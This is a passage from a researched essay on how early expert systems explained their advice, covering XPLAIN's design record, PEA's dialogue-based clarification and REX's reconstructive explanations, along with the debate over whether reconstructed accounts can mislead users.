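Some questions were about the program's methods. One person asked how it calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was lower than they expected. Others were requests for justification. When someone asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

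The third kind came from people who weren't sure what the program's questions meant. One question was whether the patient's renal function was stable. One patient's renal function was abnormal but not changing, and the user didn't know if that counted as stable, which Swartout said it did.

The old explanations could answer only the first kind of question. Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer the second as well, but not the third. This gap is significant because a user who misunderstands one of the program's questions may enter the wrong data, and the program will then give a sound justification for a dose that doesn't suit the patient.

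Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, and he doesn't report how many people took part or how often each kind of question came up. The trials show that some medical users asked for justifications without prompting, but not how much a good answer would have helped.

### A program that writes the advisor

The simplest way to supply justifications is to write them in advance and attach them to the code. Swartout saw three problems with this. Someone might change the code and forget to change the text, and the programmer would have to anticipate every question. The computer would also have no model of what the text meant, which would make it hard for the program to draw analogies or to explain the same step at different levels of detail. He first planned to build a record of the program's design by hand. But he came to think that once a computer had enough knowledge to explain a program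 properly, it would take little more work to have the computer write the program too. XPLAIN therefore writes the advisor and keeps a record of how it did so. It has five parts:

- The *domain model* contains facts about digitalis and the heart, mostly about what causes what. Swartout compares these to what medical students learn in class during their first two years.
- The *domain principles* are general methods for tasks such as prescribing a drug, which students learn later by watching experienced doctors.
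- The *writer* combines the facts and the methods to produce the advisor's code.
- The *refinement structure* is the writer's record of its work. It is a tree with the goal "administer digitalis" at the top, more specific goals below it, and the operations the computer actually runs at the bottom.
- The *English generator* turns parts of this record into answers for the user.

The writer creates the advisor once, before a doctor uses it, and doesn't change it during a consultation (Swartout, 1981, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*).

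### From a goal to a justification

One branch of the tree concerns patients who may be especially sensitive to digitalis. The writer develops it as follows.

1. It takes up the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity and looks for a principle that can achieve it. It finds one for anticipating the toxicity of any drug.
2. The principle includes a pattern, which Swartout calls the domain rationale. The pattern fits any finding that causes a dangerous change in the patient, provided that too much of the drug causes the same change.
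3. The writer compares this pattern with the domain model. In the model, an increase in digitalis raises the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium and low potassium also raise automaticity, so both fit the pattern.
4. The principle also includes a method: if the finding exists, reduce the dose of the drug, and otherwise maintain it. The writer fills in the blanks twice, which gives one check for high calcium and another for low potassium.
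5. It then has to decide what the advisor should do if a patient has both. A second principle puts the checks in sequence, so that each one reduces the dose left by the one before. This principle applies only if neither finding causes the other and if having both is worse than having one. It also requires each check to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.
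6. The writer works out the remaining details, such as how to find out the patient's calcium level, until it reaches basic operations. At each stage it records the principle it used and what fitted the pattern.

When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the user types WHY, the generator goes back up the tree from that question. It first gives the goal, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then fills in the blanks in the pattern to explain that low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and that increased digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally, it gives the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the user asks WHY again at the calcium question, the generator gives a shorter answer that leaves out the link to fibrillation, which the user has just read, and adds that the advisor treats calcium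 the same way as potassium.

The generator also hides bookkeeping steps from doctors. A developer can mark a step in a principle as of interest only to programmers, and the mark carries over to all the code that the writer makes from that step. Someone maintaining the program can still choose to see these steps.

If the user wants an overview, the generator can describe the principle in its general form. The description says that the advisor looks for findings that cause a dangerous change digitalis also causes, then lists the three it considers: high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. This resembles NEOMYCIN's abstract explanations, but also gives the reason these findings belong together. A student who understood it could work out whether a fourth finding should be on the list.

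### What the successor added

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and his colleagues developed XPLAIN's approach into the Explainable Expert Systems framework. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes what the framework could do. Part of the project dealt with dialogue, so that users could ask follow-up questions. The framework also improved the design record.

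The main addition to the record was a step called reformulation. If the writer has no plan for a goal, it uses the definitions in the domain model to restate the goal in terms for which it has a plan. Paris illustrates this with an advisor that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. Suppose a user wants a program that is easier to maintain. The table shows how the writer gets from this goal to a specific piece of advice.

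| Goal | How the writer derives it |
|---|---|
| Apply changes that improve maintainability | From a general plan for improving any characteristic of a program |
| Apply *local* changes that improve maintainability | By splitting the changes into local ones, which it can judge from a single expression, and all others |
| Apply local changes that replace a construct with one of more general use | From the model's definition of a change that improves maintainability |
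| Replace SETQ with SETF | By going through the known changes that fit this description |

SETQ gives a value to a simple variable, while SETF can also give values to other kinds of storage locations. If the user asks why SETF is better, the advisor can answer using these two facts and the third row of the table.

Because the framework stores definitions of its terms, it can also explain what they mean. Paris notes that novices need these explanations to answer the system's questions, and that experts may want to check whether the system uses a word as they do. This would help with the third kind of question from 1979, if the builders had defined "stable".

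### Accurate about the program

The framework's explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate", according to Paris, because the system generates them from the same knowledge as the program. This is an advantage over separately written text. In XPLAIN, the writer added the potassium check to the advisor because low potassium matched the pattern, and the explanation gives the user that match as the reason. If a developer corrects the domain model and reruns the writer, both the code and the explanation change.

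But the guarantee covers only how a step came to be in the program. XPLAIN would faithfully repeat a false cause in its domain model, as with the false rule about red hair in NEOMYCIN, but would also give a mechanism for it. A cardiologist would at least see which claim to dispute. Someone who knew less might find the advice more convincing because it came with a mechanism.

Swartout found a real mistake of this sort in the old advisor while rebuilding it. The program treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When he tried to fit myxedema into the new model, it failed the requirement that its effect add to those of the other findings. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have allowed for it in a different calculation. The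 old trace accurately reported the factor of 0.67 but gave no hint that it was misapplied. Swartout discovered the error because he had to state the reason for the step, so the benefit again went to the program's builder.

XPLAIN also justifies the direction of a change much better than its size. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13, above the new advisor's threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. It can print this formula, but it can't explain why the factor is 0.8. The old advisor used a factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 10, so it would have reduced the dose for a patient with a calcium level of 10.5, when the new one would not. The explanation about automaticity fits both programs equally well, so a doctor can't use it to choose between them.

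The same is true of the part of XPLAIN's advisor that looks for signs of poisoning. Following the cardiologists Swartout consulted, it classes the signs as highly specific, moderately specific or non-specific, and weights them 4, 2 and 1. A user who asks about one sign learns that digitalis may cause it and that it is highly specific, but not why it should count four times as much as a non-specific sign.

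The explanations leave out some of the medical reasons in the design. XPLAIN can't explain the conditions that the writer checks before it uses a principle. A doctor whose patient has both high calcium and low potassium can get a reason for each reduction, but not for making both. Swartout admitted that this was a medical question the program should be able to answer.

He also wanted the program to indicate how much its advice mattered. If it recommended at 11 p.m. that the next dose be given in three hours, a doctor who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for so long that a few hours make little difference, but XPLAIN could not indicate this.

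Finally, the advisor doesn't use the causal knowledge when treating a patient. It runs the checks that the writer produced earlier, and would reduce the dose even for an unusual patient in whom calcium didn't have its normal effect. As with the freezer in the cold garage, a person has to notice the exception. XPLAIN's justification gives them the information to do so, but Swartout reports no trial of whether it helped users tell good advice from bad.

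XPLAIN's explanations leave out details but aren't deliberately inaccurate. Swartout wondered whether they sometimes should be, since teachers often begin with a simplified account that isn't quite true. One version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one made larger cuts for lower levels. He suggested keeping the older version, describing it to the user first, and then explaining how the current one differs. These "white lies", as he called them, would make the explanation unfaithful at first, but the program would have a record of exactly where the simple account was wrong.

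### Cost and uptake

Swartout writes that much of the effort in building XPLAIN went into deciding how to represent the domain model and the principles, and that having the writer produce code from them was then relatively easy. But he avoided several hard problems in automatic programming, such as choosing between different ways to write the same program, recovering from dead ends and making the code efficient. He doesn't say how long XPLAIN took to build.

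Swartout also rebuilt only parts of one advisor. The old program checked six kinds of sensitivity and the new one checked three, though he had decided that two of the others, thyroid function and advanced age, didn't belong on the list. XPLAIN also generated the code for assessing toxicity, but not the code for judging whether digitalis is working, adjusting the dose in response, or calculating how fast the drug leaves the body. Swartout expected these missing parts to need a fair amount of programming but no major new ideas.

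A team with a working expert system would have had to rebuild it to get these justifications. XPLAIN could include hand-written code and translate it into English, but it couldn't justify that code because it had no record of the code's design. Swartout considered a program that would read existing code and work out the reasons behind it. He thought such a program would need as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and that the same code might fit more than one set of reasons.

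Builders could hope to make up for some of the work by reusing the knowledge. Swartout thought that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a new domain model. He didn't try this with a second drug, but when he added the assessment of toxicity, he reused much of the existing model and didn't have to change how the writer worked.

Researchers applied the later framework to more subjects, but only on a small scale. Paris lists three "demonstration-size" systems: the Lisp advisor; a prototype for diagnosing faults in local computer networks, built with the computer company DEC; and a prototype for assisting cardiologists in intensive care, built with Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles. A doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania also used the framework to build an expert system. Paris doesn't mention any system in routine use.

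Other groups made more use of the component that planned the text of explanations than of the design record. Researchers at Saarbrücken and at a German national research centre built on it, and Johanna Moore used it in several tutoring systems at Pittsburgh. The planner may have spread further partly because researchers could adapt it for their own projects, whereas the design record was useful only to people willing to build an expert system this way from the start.

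## The Program Enhancement Advisor: explanation as dialogue

XPLAIN could justify a step but couldn't detect whether the user understood the justification. A human adviser finds out by talking to the person, so in the 1980s several researchers studied transcripts of people giving advice, to see what a program would need in order to do the same.

### Advice as negotiation

Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, studied transcripts of a radio show on which callers asked an expert for financial advice. They regarded the show as a "naturally occurring" expert system and concluded that its conversations were best described as negotiation. They argued that expert systems should let users direct the conversation, and should consider users' goals and expectations both when interpreting what they say and when answering.

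Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986), in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, explain that people negotiate because a responsible person won't accept advice without being able to ask what it means, check their understanding, hear the reason for it and change the description of the problem. In one of their examples, an adviser tells a house buyer to get an "engineering inspection clause". The buyer asks what that is, and learns that it lets a buyer back out if an engineer finds faults that the owner won't repair. In another, a taxpayer is told to file as a single person and objects, "Even though I'm married?" The adviser replies that the taxpayer wasn't married during that tax year.

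The facts of the case may also change during the conversation. Finin and colleagues reproduce an interview in which a patient tells a doctor about diarrhoea. When the doctor asks what the patient means, the patient says it wasn't diarrhoea and struggles to describe it. A program that had recorded "diarrhoea" without asking would have reasoned from a false premise. Finin and colleagues also use the question about stable renal function that had confused a user of the Digitalis Advisor.

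Radio callers chose to discuss a problem with a human expert, so the transcripts don't show that people would negotiate with a computer. But they are consistent with Coombs and Alty's observation that sessions between human advisers and computer users went better when the two shared control.

### Answers that a trace can't supply

Gilbert cites studies of transcripts, including Kidd's *The Consultative Role of an Expert System* (1985) and work by Pollack and colleagues, as evidence that people explain things in many ways besides giving a trace. He classifies these explanations by the knowledge an answer requires, because questions such as "Why?" are often too ambiguous to classify.

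Gilbert's scheme divides knowledge into three levels: knowledge about the case, about the subject, and about the subject knowledge itself. It also divides knowledge into four kinds: what things exist and how they are related, what follows by definition or analysis, what causes or precedes what, and how the system itself works. This gives twelve combinations and about 20 types of answer. According to Gilbert, a typical advisory system could classify a case and prescribe something for it, and MYCIN's HOW and WHY covered two more types. Systems usually couldn't give the others, which include definitions, examples and accounts of strategy, because they lacked the knowledge or because their builders had stored it in a form the explanation program couldn't read. Gilbert's group used the scheme in an expert system that advised people about social security benefits.

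A program that can give 20 types of answer has to find out which one the user wants. Gilbert thought that the program and the user should work this out together, so that the explanation emerges from their conversation. His example uses letters for facts, but it can be restated with the freezer. Suppose a neighbour knows that the power was off for three days and that nobody added ice, and concludes that the food has thawed. The neighbour assumes that the householder knows how long the power was off, and says only that the food has thawed because there was no ice. But the householder already knew about the ice, and thought the power had been off for only an hour.

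The householder may guess the missing fact and reply, "Oh, so the power must have been off for days." The neighbour then learns, without asking, which fact the householder was missing. If the householder can't guess and asks why, the neighbour has to go through the other facts, because he or she can't tell from the question which one is missing. Gilbert points out that when the householder guesses, an observer couldn't say who had explained the thawing to whom.

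He suggests that speakers who don't know what a listener knows should presume that the listener knows everything necessary, and rely on the listener to ask if not. This saves them from questioning the listener first. His only evidence that people do this is introspection, but the strategy is attractive for a program, which usually has little information about its user. The program must then be able to handle the user's questions.

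### Planning what to say

*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that can clarify an explanation the user misunderstood and answer follow-up questions in the context of the conversation. Johanna Moore and her colleagues demonstrated it in the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), a Lisp advisor built with the Explainable Expert Systems framework.

They also began with human conversations, including some that Moore taped between first-year computing students and teaching assistants. *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* (Moore and Paris, 1993) reproduces one about the programming language C. The teaching assistant says that C is "call-by-value", meaning that a procedure works on a copy of the value it receives, so the original doesn't change. The student immediately asks, "What's call-by-value?" The teaching assistant then works through an example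 instead of repeating the definition. A variable V has the value 3, and a procedure adds 1 to its copy. The copy becomes 4, and V is still 3.

To respond like this, a program needs a record of how it has already tried to define the term. Many earlier text generators relied on schemas, fixed patterns for arranging a text. A schema for recommending a change to a program might consist of a recommendation, then a comparison of the old and new code, then a definition. As Moore and Paris point out, it wouldn't record that the comparison is meant to persuade the user, or that the definition is there because the user may not know a word. If the user didn't understand, the program couldn't identify which part had failed, so it could only try another way to achieve the overall purpose.

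PEA's text planner starts from a discourse goal, which is a change it is meant to bring about in the user, such as making the user know a concept or want to do something. It achieves these goals with plan operators, which have four parts:

- The *effect* is the goal that the operator can achieve.
- The *constraints* are conditions on the subject, the user or the conversation so far.
- The *nucleus* is the main point to get across.
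- The *satellites* are supporting points, some of them optional.

The planner breaks a goal into smaller goals until it reaches single acts, such as informing the user of a fact, which another program turns into English. It treats its knowledge of Lisp as correct, so it applies constraints about Lisp strictly. If a constraint concerns the user, the planner may assume that it holds and record the assumption. It stores the finished plan with the goals, the assumptions and the operators it could have used instead.

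### One "Why?" and two "Huh?"s

*Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) includes a short session with PEA and the plans behind it. PEA's user model records its assumptions about what the user knows and wants. It initially lists a few basic concepts for every user, such as functions and storage locations. PEA then reads the user's program and adds the concepts behind any Lisp functions it recognises. The user says that the program should be easier to read and maintain, so PEA adds these two goals to the model. The session continues as follows.

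1. PEA recommends replacing (SETQ X 1) with (SETF X 1). The operator for recommendations has an optional satellite for persuading the user, but PEA is in its terse mode and leaves it out.
2. The user types "Why?" PEA interprets this as a sign that the user isn't yet convinced, and adopts the goal of persuading the user to make the change.
3. It chooses an operator that persuades people by appealing to a goal they already have. The design record contains six goals that led to the recommendation. The user shares two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. PEA picks the second because it is more specific, which avoids explaining what the user already knows.
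4. PEA answers that it is making the program easier to maintain by substituting constructs with a more general use. SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while SETQ works only for simple variables.
5. Nothing in the user model indicates that the user knows what a generalized variable is. In verbose mode PEA would have defined the term. In terse mode it uses the term anyway and marks that part of the plan with the assumption that the user knows it.
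6. The user types "Huh?" PEA searches the stored plan for what might have gone wrong, finds the assumption and adopts the goal of explaining generalized variables.
7. PEA explains that simple variables are storage locations named by symbols, and that a generalized variable is a storage location that any access function can name.
8. The user types "Huh?" again. The latest plan contains no assumptions, so PEA concludes that the description as a whole has failed. It gives two examples, the first and second parts of a *cons*, which is a pair of values in Lisp. The user's program contains the functions that retrieve these parts, so the examples should be familiar.

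PEA had three suitable ways to describe a generalized variable, and chose among them by counting the concepts in each description that the user already knew.

| Type of description | Known concepts | When PEA used it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the broader class it belongs to | 2 | Not used |
| Generalise from something familiar | 4 | After the first "Huh?" |
| Give familiar examples | 2 | After the second "Huh?" |

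After the second "Huh?", the two remaining descriptions tied on this criterion. PEA chose the examples because it has a rule to prefer them when a description of a concept has failed. The teaching assistant also used examples in that situation.

The user typed the same word twice and got two different answers, because PEA consulted a different plan each time. But PEA was still guessing at what the user hadn't understood. Its answer to "Why?" had also defined a change that improves maintainability as one whose "right-hand side's use is more general than its left-hand side's use". That definition could easily have baffled the user, but PEA had recorded no assumption about it, so it explained generalized variables instead. A user who wanted the definition explained would have had to ask again.

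PEA can also recover if its user model is wrong. Suppose the model had wrongly indicated that the user knew about generalized variables. PEA would have recorded no assumption and would have tried to explain the whole recommendation another way. If it had no other way, it would have offered a menu of questions, including "What is a generalized variable?"

### Feedback instead of a detailed user model

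Other researchers had hoped to give each user the right explanation the first time. This takes an accurate model of what the user knows, and Moore and Paris thought that programs would rarely have one. Writing a detailed model of each user by hand takes too long and leads to mistakes. Moore and Paris also cited Karen Sparck Jones, who doubted that programs could acquire such models automatically. Gilbert objected to modeling users' plans as well, because people often don't have stable, well-defined plans.

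Human advisers also manage without detailed models of the people they advise. In one of Moore's recordings, a student responds to an explanation with "Oh... uh... uh..." and the teacher offers another method. A teacher who had known exactly what the student understood would have given the right explanation first. Moore and Paris also cite studies by Falzon and Cahour, in which experts quickly decided what type of person they were talking to, adjusted their answers to suit, and revised this judgement if the person's reactions suggested it was wrong.

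Kass and Finin (1988), in *The need for user models in generating expert system explanation*, argued for user models and described GUMAC, a system with rules for acquiring a user's beliefs. Moore and Paris disagreed only in arguing that a program shouldn't depend on the model being complete or correct. PEA uses a model to choose goals the user cares about and examples the user will recognise, and Moore and Paris planned to add some of Kass's rules.

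This is a sensible position for an advisor like PEA, where a poor first answer wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Terse answers would be riskier for a doctor entering data for a drug dose. Feedback helps only when users notice that they haven't understood, and a doctor who misunderstands "stable" may not realise it. Moore and Paris suggest that if PEA defines a concept and the user doesn't ask about it, PEA could conclude that the user now knows it. But they say researchers would first have to study what people's follow-up behaviour indicates.

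PEA also accepts feedback only after it has finished an explanation. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which taught people about electrical circuits, paused after every sentence so the user could choose a question from a menu. It could postpone a question about something it planned to cover later. Moore and Paris thought this approach suited tutoring, where the program has a curriculum to get through, but they believed users of an expert system should decide how much explanation they get.

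### What users couldn't negotiate

PEA's users could negotiate the explanation but had much less influence over the advice. They chose which qualities of the program to improve, and PEA selected the changes. A radio caller can add a fact or reject an unsuitable remedy, and the expert may then change the advice. In the session with PEA, every follow-up question leads to more explanation of the same recommendation.

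Decitre, Grossi and colleagues, working on a system for financial investors, divided advice-giving into three overlapping activities: formulating the problem, solving it and explaining the solution. They concentrated on formulating the problem, and Moore and her colleagues on explanation. A program that negotiated as Pollack and colleagues described would need all three activities, and would have to be able to reopen the problem when a user questioned the explanation.

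The user model makes this harder because it treats the user's knowledge as a subset of PEA's and cannot represent a belief that conflicts with PEA's. If a programmer objects that a colleague's software can't handle SETF, PEA cannot record the objection. It might try to persuade the programmer again, even though the programmer may well be right.

Dialogue also can't supply knowledge that the builders left out. PEA's definition of a change that improves maintainability doesn't explain why more general constructs are easier to maintain. If the user asks why, PEA can rephrase the definition or give examples, but neither would justify it. When PEA changes its answer, it only selects different facts from the same knowledge, so later attempts repeat any errors in that knowledge.

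### Hand-built operators and untested dialogues

Moore and her colleagues wrote the plan operators by hand, after studying how people explain things. To choose among the operators that could achieve a goal, PEA scores each one on five factors, including how many assumptions it would require and how much text it would produce. PEA then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A weight of −0.9 on assumptions, for instance, makes PEA strongly avoid them. The researchers also set the weights by hand, and these stay the same throughout a conversation, even if the user repeatedly types "Huh?"

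The operators turned out to be reusable. Moore and Paris (1991) report in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that many of them, including operators for defining terms and justifying the system's actions, also worked in the framework's network and cardiac systems and in one for diagnosing faults in a space station. Builders therefore did not have to write a whole new set for each subject, though they would probably need to add some operators.

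None of these papers on PEA reports a trial with users, so it is unknown how often PEA interpreted "Huh?" correctly, or whether its answers helped programmers reject bad recommendations. The published session shows only that the method can work. Users also had to type their questions in a restricted form of English, which today's chat-based language models don't require, so it is unclear how much ordinary conversation PEA could have handled. Moore and Swartout added a practical alternative to typing, an interface that let users highlight part of an explanation and choose a question about it from a menu. But Finin and colleagues had argued that menus couldn't replace free conversation, because users often can't state their problem precisely or don't understand the system's terms.

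### Whether people would ask

PEA can improve an explanation only if the user responds to it. Gilbert noticed that explanations occur throughout conversations between people, but that studies of people using computers had found very few. They were rare even in experiments by Rogers in which a hidden person played the computer.

Gilbert offers three possible reasons. Computers have no reputation for explaining things well, so people may not bother to ask. Talking to a computer is socially strange and may encourage people to give orders instead of asking for reasons. And most systems of the time couldn't give useful explanations. Rogers's experiments suggest the last reason isn't enough, because people seldom asked even when a person could have answered. If Gilbert is right about reputation, a program that explained itself well might still get few questions until its users learned to expect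 good answers.

He also thought that people generally want an explanation only when something surprises them. Those who consult an expert system seldom have a firm idea of what it will recommend. They are most likely to ask for an explanation when they try to make sense of the advice afterwards and can't. Users who have found their own explanation therefore have little reason to ask for another, even if theirs is wrong. A programmer who believes that SETF is just a newer name for SETQ would probably accept PEA's recommendation without a question, and nothing would prompt PEA to correct the mistake.

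## REX: explanations built separately from the reasoning

PEA could reword an explanation, but it always drew on the same knowledge as the advice. Michael Wick and William Thompson thought an explainer should be free to use other knowledge, and even to reach the answer by another route. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they criticise existing explanations as little more than traces of detailed steps, and argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They had already made this case in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), and had contrasted the line of reasoning with the line of explanation in a 1988 workshop paper written with Paris.

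On this view, explaining an answer is a separate problem that requires its own knowledge and search. This second search begins once the answer is known, and it produces a reconstructive explanation. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes the task as finding "plausible connections" between elements of the expert system's reasoning. This is a weaker standard than MYCIN's, because MYCIN reported only connections it had used.

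Wick recalls heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explaining was as central to an expert system as solving the problem. By 1993, most participants in a similar workshop agreed that it was.

### How people explain their own answers

Wick took human experts as a model. He cites Ericsson and Simon for the claim that experts can't recall many details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain a solution, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of why people explain things so well.

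Suppose a student has to integrate 2x cos(x²). The student tries integration by parts, gets something more complicated and gives up on it, then guesses sin(x²), differentiates it and finds that it works. When explaining the answer to a classmate, the student may well write that substituting u = x² turns the problem into the integral of cos u, which is sin u. The student never made that substitution, but the classmate will learn more from it than from a failed attempt and a lucky guess. Researchers on reconstructive explanation took a protocol study of integral calculus, which examined what people said as they worked, as evidence that people do explain answers by a different route from the one they took to find them.

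But experts reconstruct their reasoning partly because they have forgotten the details, whereas a program can keep a complete record.

Reconstructing an explanation is also unusually safe in calculus. The classmate can check every line of the substitution, so it doesn't matter how the student really found the answer. An explanation of a diagnosis is rarely a proof, so anyone relying on it needs to know whether the program could have produced an equally plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

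### From clues to an account

Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, leaves the expert system unchanged and runs after the system has reached a conclusion. REX contains its own knowledge of the subject, which the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a textbook representation.

The published example concerns damage to a concrete dam. The version below uses invented rules, readings and wording to show the method. The dam has slid slightly downstream, and its owner wants to know why. The expert system diagnoses internal erosion, meaning that water seeping through the ground under the dam is carrying soil away. Based on Lacave and Diez's description of REX, the explanation would go through four stages.

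1. The expert system supplies clues about its reasoning. The reservoir is at its normal level, the water pressure under the dam is high, the drains carry little water, the drainage pipes are broken, the foundation has a problem, and the cause is erosion.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explanation should cover. Here it drops the reservoir level, which served only to rule out a flood, and the intermediate conclusion about the foundation.
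3. REX searches its own knowledge for a path that connects the data to the conclusion and fits the remaining clues. It finds that erosion can break pipes, that broken pipes drain slowly, that slow drainage raises the pressure under a dam, and that high pressure can make a dam slide.
4. Another module puts the path into English.

The owner could then compare two explanations of the same diagnosis.

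| | Rule trace | Reconstructed account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 8: the reservoir is at its normal level, so a flood is not the cause. | Water seeping under the dam has carried soil away. |
| 2 | Rule 21: the pressure under the dam is high and the drains carry little water, so the foundation has a problem (.8). | The ground has settled and broken the drainage pipes. |
| 3 | Rule 34: the foundation has a problem and the pipes are broken, so the cause is internal erosion (.56). | Water that the pipes would have carried off has built up and is pushing the dam upwards. |
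| 4 | – | The dam now presses less heavily on the ground, so the reservoir has pushed it downstream. |

The reconstructed account answers the owner's question much better because it justifies the diagnosis by explaining how erosion is linked to the sliding, which none of the rules do. But it also reverses the order of the evidence. It starts with erosion, as if someone had seen it happen, although the trace reaches erosion last, as a conclusion with a certainty of only .56.

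REX's explanations can follow the expert system's reasoning more or less closely. Kühn and Birk (1993) note in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* that this adjustable coupling between trace and explanation lets REX serve different audiences. In the dam example, the filter could set the coupling. With tight coupling, it would pass on every clue, and REX would have to include the reservoir level and the foundation problem in its explanation. With loose coupling, it might pass on only the readings and the diagnosis, and REX could connect them in any way its knowledge allowed. Even a tightly coupled explanation would not be a trace, because REX could still add links that the expert system had never used.

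Wick saw loose coupling as a way to free builders from designing their programs around what users could follow. If an expert system's strategy was too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute a simpler one. Clancey's group had instead rewritten basic routines in NEOMYCIN so that the program could explain what it had really done.

### A convincing account of a bad answer

Wick and Thompson define explanation as an operation that takes the working of an information-processing system as input and produces a description of it. Kühn and Birk thought this definition suited traces but was rather misleading about reconstruction. REX's account of the dam is a poor explanation under this definition, because the expert system didn't reason about settling ground or the dam's weight.

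The main objection to reconstruction is that it may deceive the user. Kühn and Birk ask what use a convincing explanation is if nothing guarantees that the program applied the knowledge in it to this problem, or will apply it to similar ones.

The diagnosis of erosion may be wrong. Suppose that mineral deposits have clogged the dam's drains and that a contractor's digger broke the pipes. Clogged drains also raise the pressure under a dam and can make it slide, so the erosion account still fits every reading, and each causal link in it is true in general. The owner might pay to fill cavities that don't exist, when the drains only need cleaning and repair. The reconstructed account supplies a mechanism where evidence of erosion is missing. The trace is harder to read, but an engineer who studied it could see that only the broken pipes pointed specifically to erosion, and that no rule had checked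 the drain water for soil.

The answer may also be right for a bad reason. Suppose someone has added a rule that the cause is erosion if the dam is more than 50 years old. This dam is 60 years old and does have erosion. REX leaves out the dam's age, which has no place in the chain of causes, and gives the same account as before. The owner gets a correct diagnosis and a true explanation. But neither the owner nor the program's builders find out that the program will diagnose erosion in every dam over 50 years old, and the next owner may get the same account even if their dam has no erosion.

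In both cases REX works as designed. The danger is that it is good at finding a sensible argument for whatever conclusion it receives. This is harder to deal with than a bug, which engineers could fix.

### What the defenders answer

Kühn and Birk agree that the objection holds for developers, who want to verify that the program uses its knowledge correctly and need a trace to do so.

Kühn and Birk argue that an accurate assessment of the solution is more important for end users. They compare three solutions to the same problem: the one that would work best in practice, the one the expert system proposes, and the one the explainer can support with the most convincing arguments. Users are better off the closer the system's and the explainer's solutions are to the one that would work best. How close those two are to each other matters much less. If clogged drains are the true cause, an explainer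 that argues for them helps the owner, even though it contradicts the expert system.

Kühn and Birk also assume that the explainer's preferred solution will usually be better than the expert system's. The explainer can concentrate on one part of the solution and use everything relevant to it, while the expert system probably had to leave out some knowledge to reach an answer. This is plausible, but in their program the explainer and the expert system use the same knowledge base, so a false fact could cause errors in both. REX uses separate knowledge, so it is less likely to repeat the expert system's mistakes.

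Their argument depends on the explainer being able to disagree with the system's conclusion. Kühn and Birk's program, which explained plans for machining metal parts, could report that it was unable to justify a value or that its knowledge supported a different one. REX instead looks for a path to a conclusion that the expert system has already reached. Finding a path is evidence for the conclusion only if REX would probably have failed to find one to a wrong conclusion.

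Suppose an expert system is right 80% of the time, and two explainers each find a satisfactory account for 98% of its correct answers. The explainers differ in how often they also find one for a wrong answer.

| | Lenient explainer | Strict explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers for which it finds an account | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that an answer with an account is correct | 81% | 91% |
| Chance that an answer without an account is correct | 44% | 12% |

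A satisfactory account from the lenient explainer should raise a user's confidence only from 80% to 81%, but it may well raise it much more. The strict explainer is more useful, especially when it fails, because an answer it can't explain is probably wrong. A designer who wants a good explanation for every answer would still choose the lenient one.

Wick went further than Kühn and Birk and suggested that reconstruction could expose faults, just as people often notice mistakes in their work while explaining it to someone else. If an expert system has learned rules from experience, trying to justify them from other knowledge might reveal exceptions that the learning program missed. For example, an explainer that tried to justify the rule about old dams would find that age alone doesn't cause erosion. But if the filter drops the dam's age, as it did above, the explainer won't try to justify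 the rule, and the fault will remain hidden. This benefit therefore requires fairly tight coupling and an explainer that reports its failures.

Wick also proposed that an expert system could use a reconstructive explainer to find how its hypotheses might have arisen, and significantly raise its confidence rating for those that several problem-solving methods supported. This would be sound if the methods tended to make different mistakes. With the lenient explainer in the table, there would be almost no reason to raise the rating.

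### Which explanation for which purpose

Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of explanation a reconstructed account is presented as. Wick uses a distinction from Chandrasekaran and colleagues between world explanations, which cover topics such as how the heart works, and decision explanations, which cover the steps taken to solve a problem. REX's account of the dam is a good world explanation of how erosion can make a dam slide. It misleads the owner if it looks like a decision explanation, for instance if it is worded as "I concluded this because". Wick and Thompson's approach would be easier to defend if the program labeled each explanation by kind.

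A student who wants to know how dams fail needs only the world explanation, and the expert system's rules would be a distraction. An engineer who has to repair this dam can use the account to decide what to inspect, since erosion should leave soil in the drain water. But the engineer also needs to know which facts the program relied on, and the account may not include them all. An owner deciding whether to use the program on 20 other dams would find the account nearly worthless as evidence, because the program may reason differently about the next dam. Traces, or a record of how often the program has been right, would be more useful. If the dam later failed and investigators wanted to know why the program had missed a warning, a reconstructed account could lead them to look for the error in the wrong place.

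Participants in the workshop that Wick summarised thought that reconstruction could answer questions such as "why not?" and "what if?" without access to the expert system's method, but only for some types of user.

### What it costs

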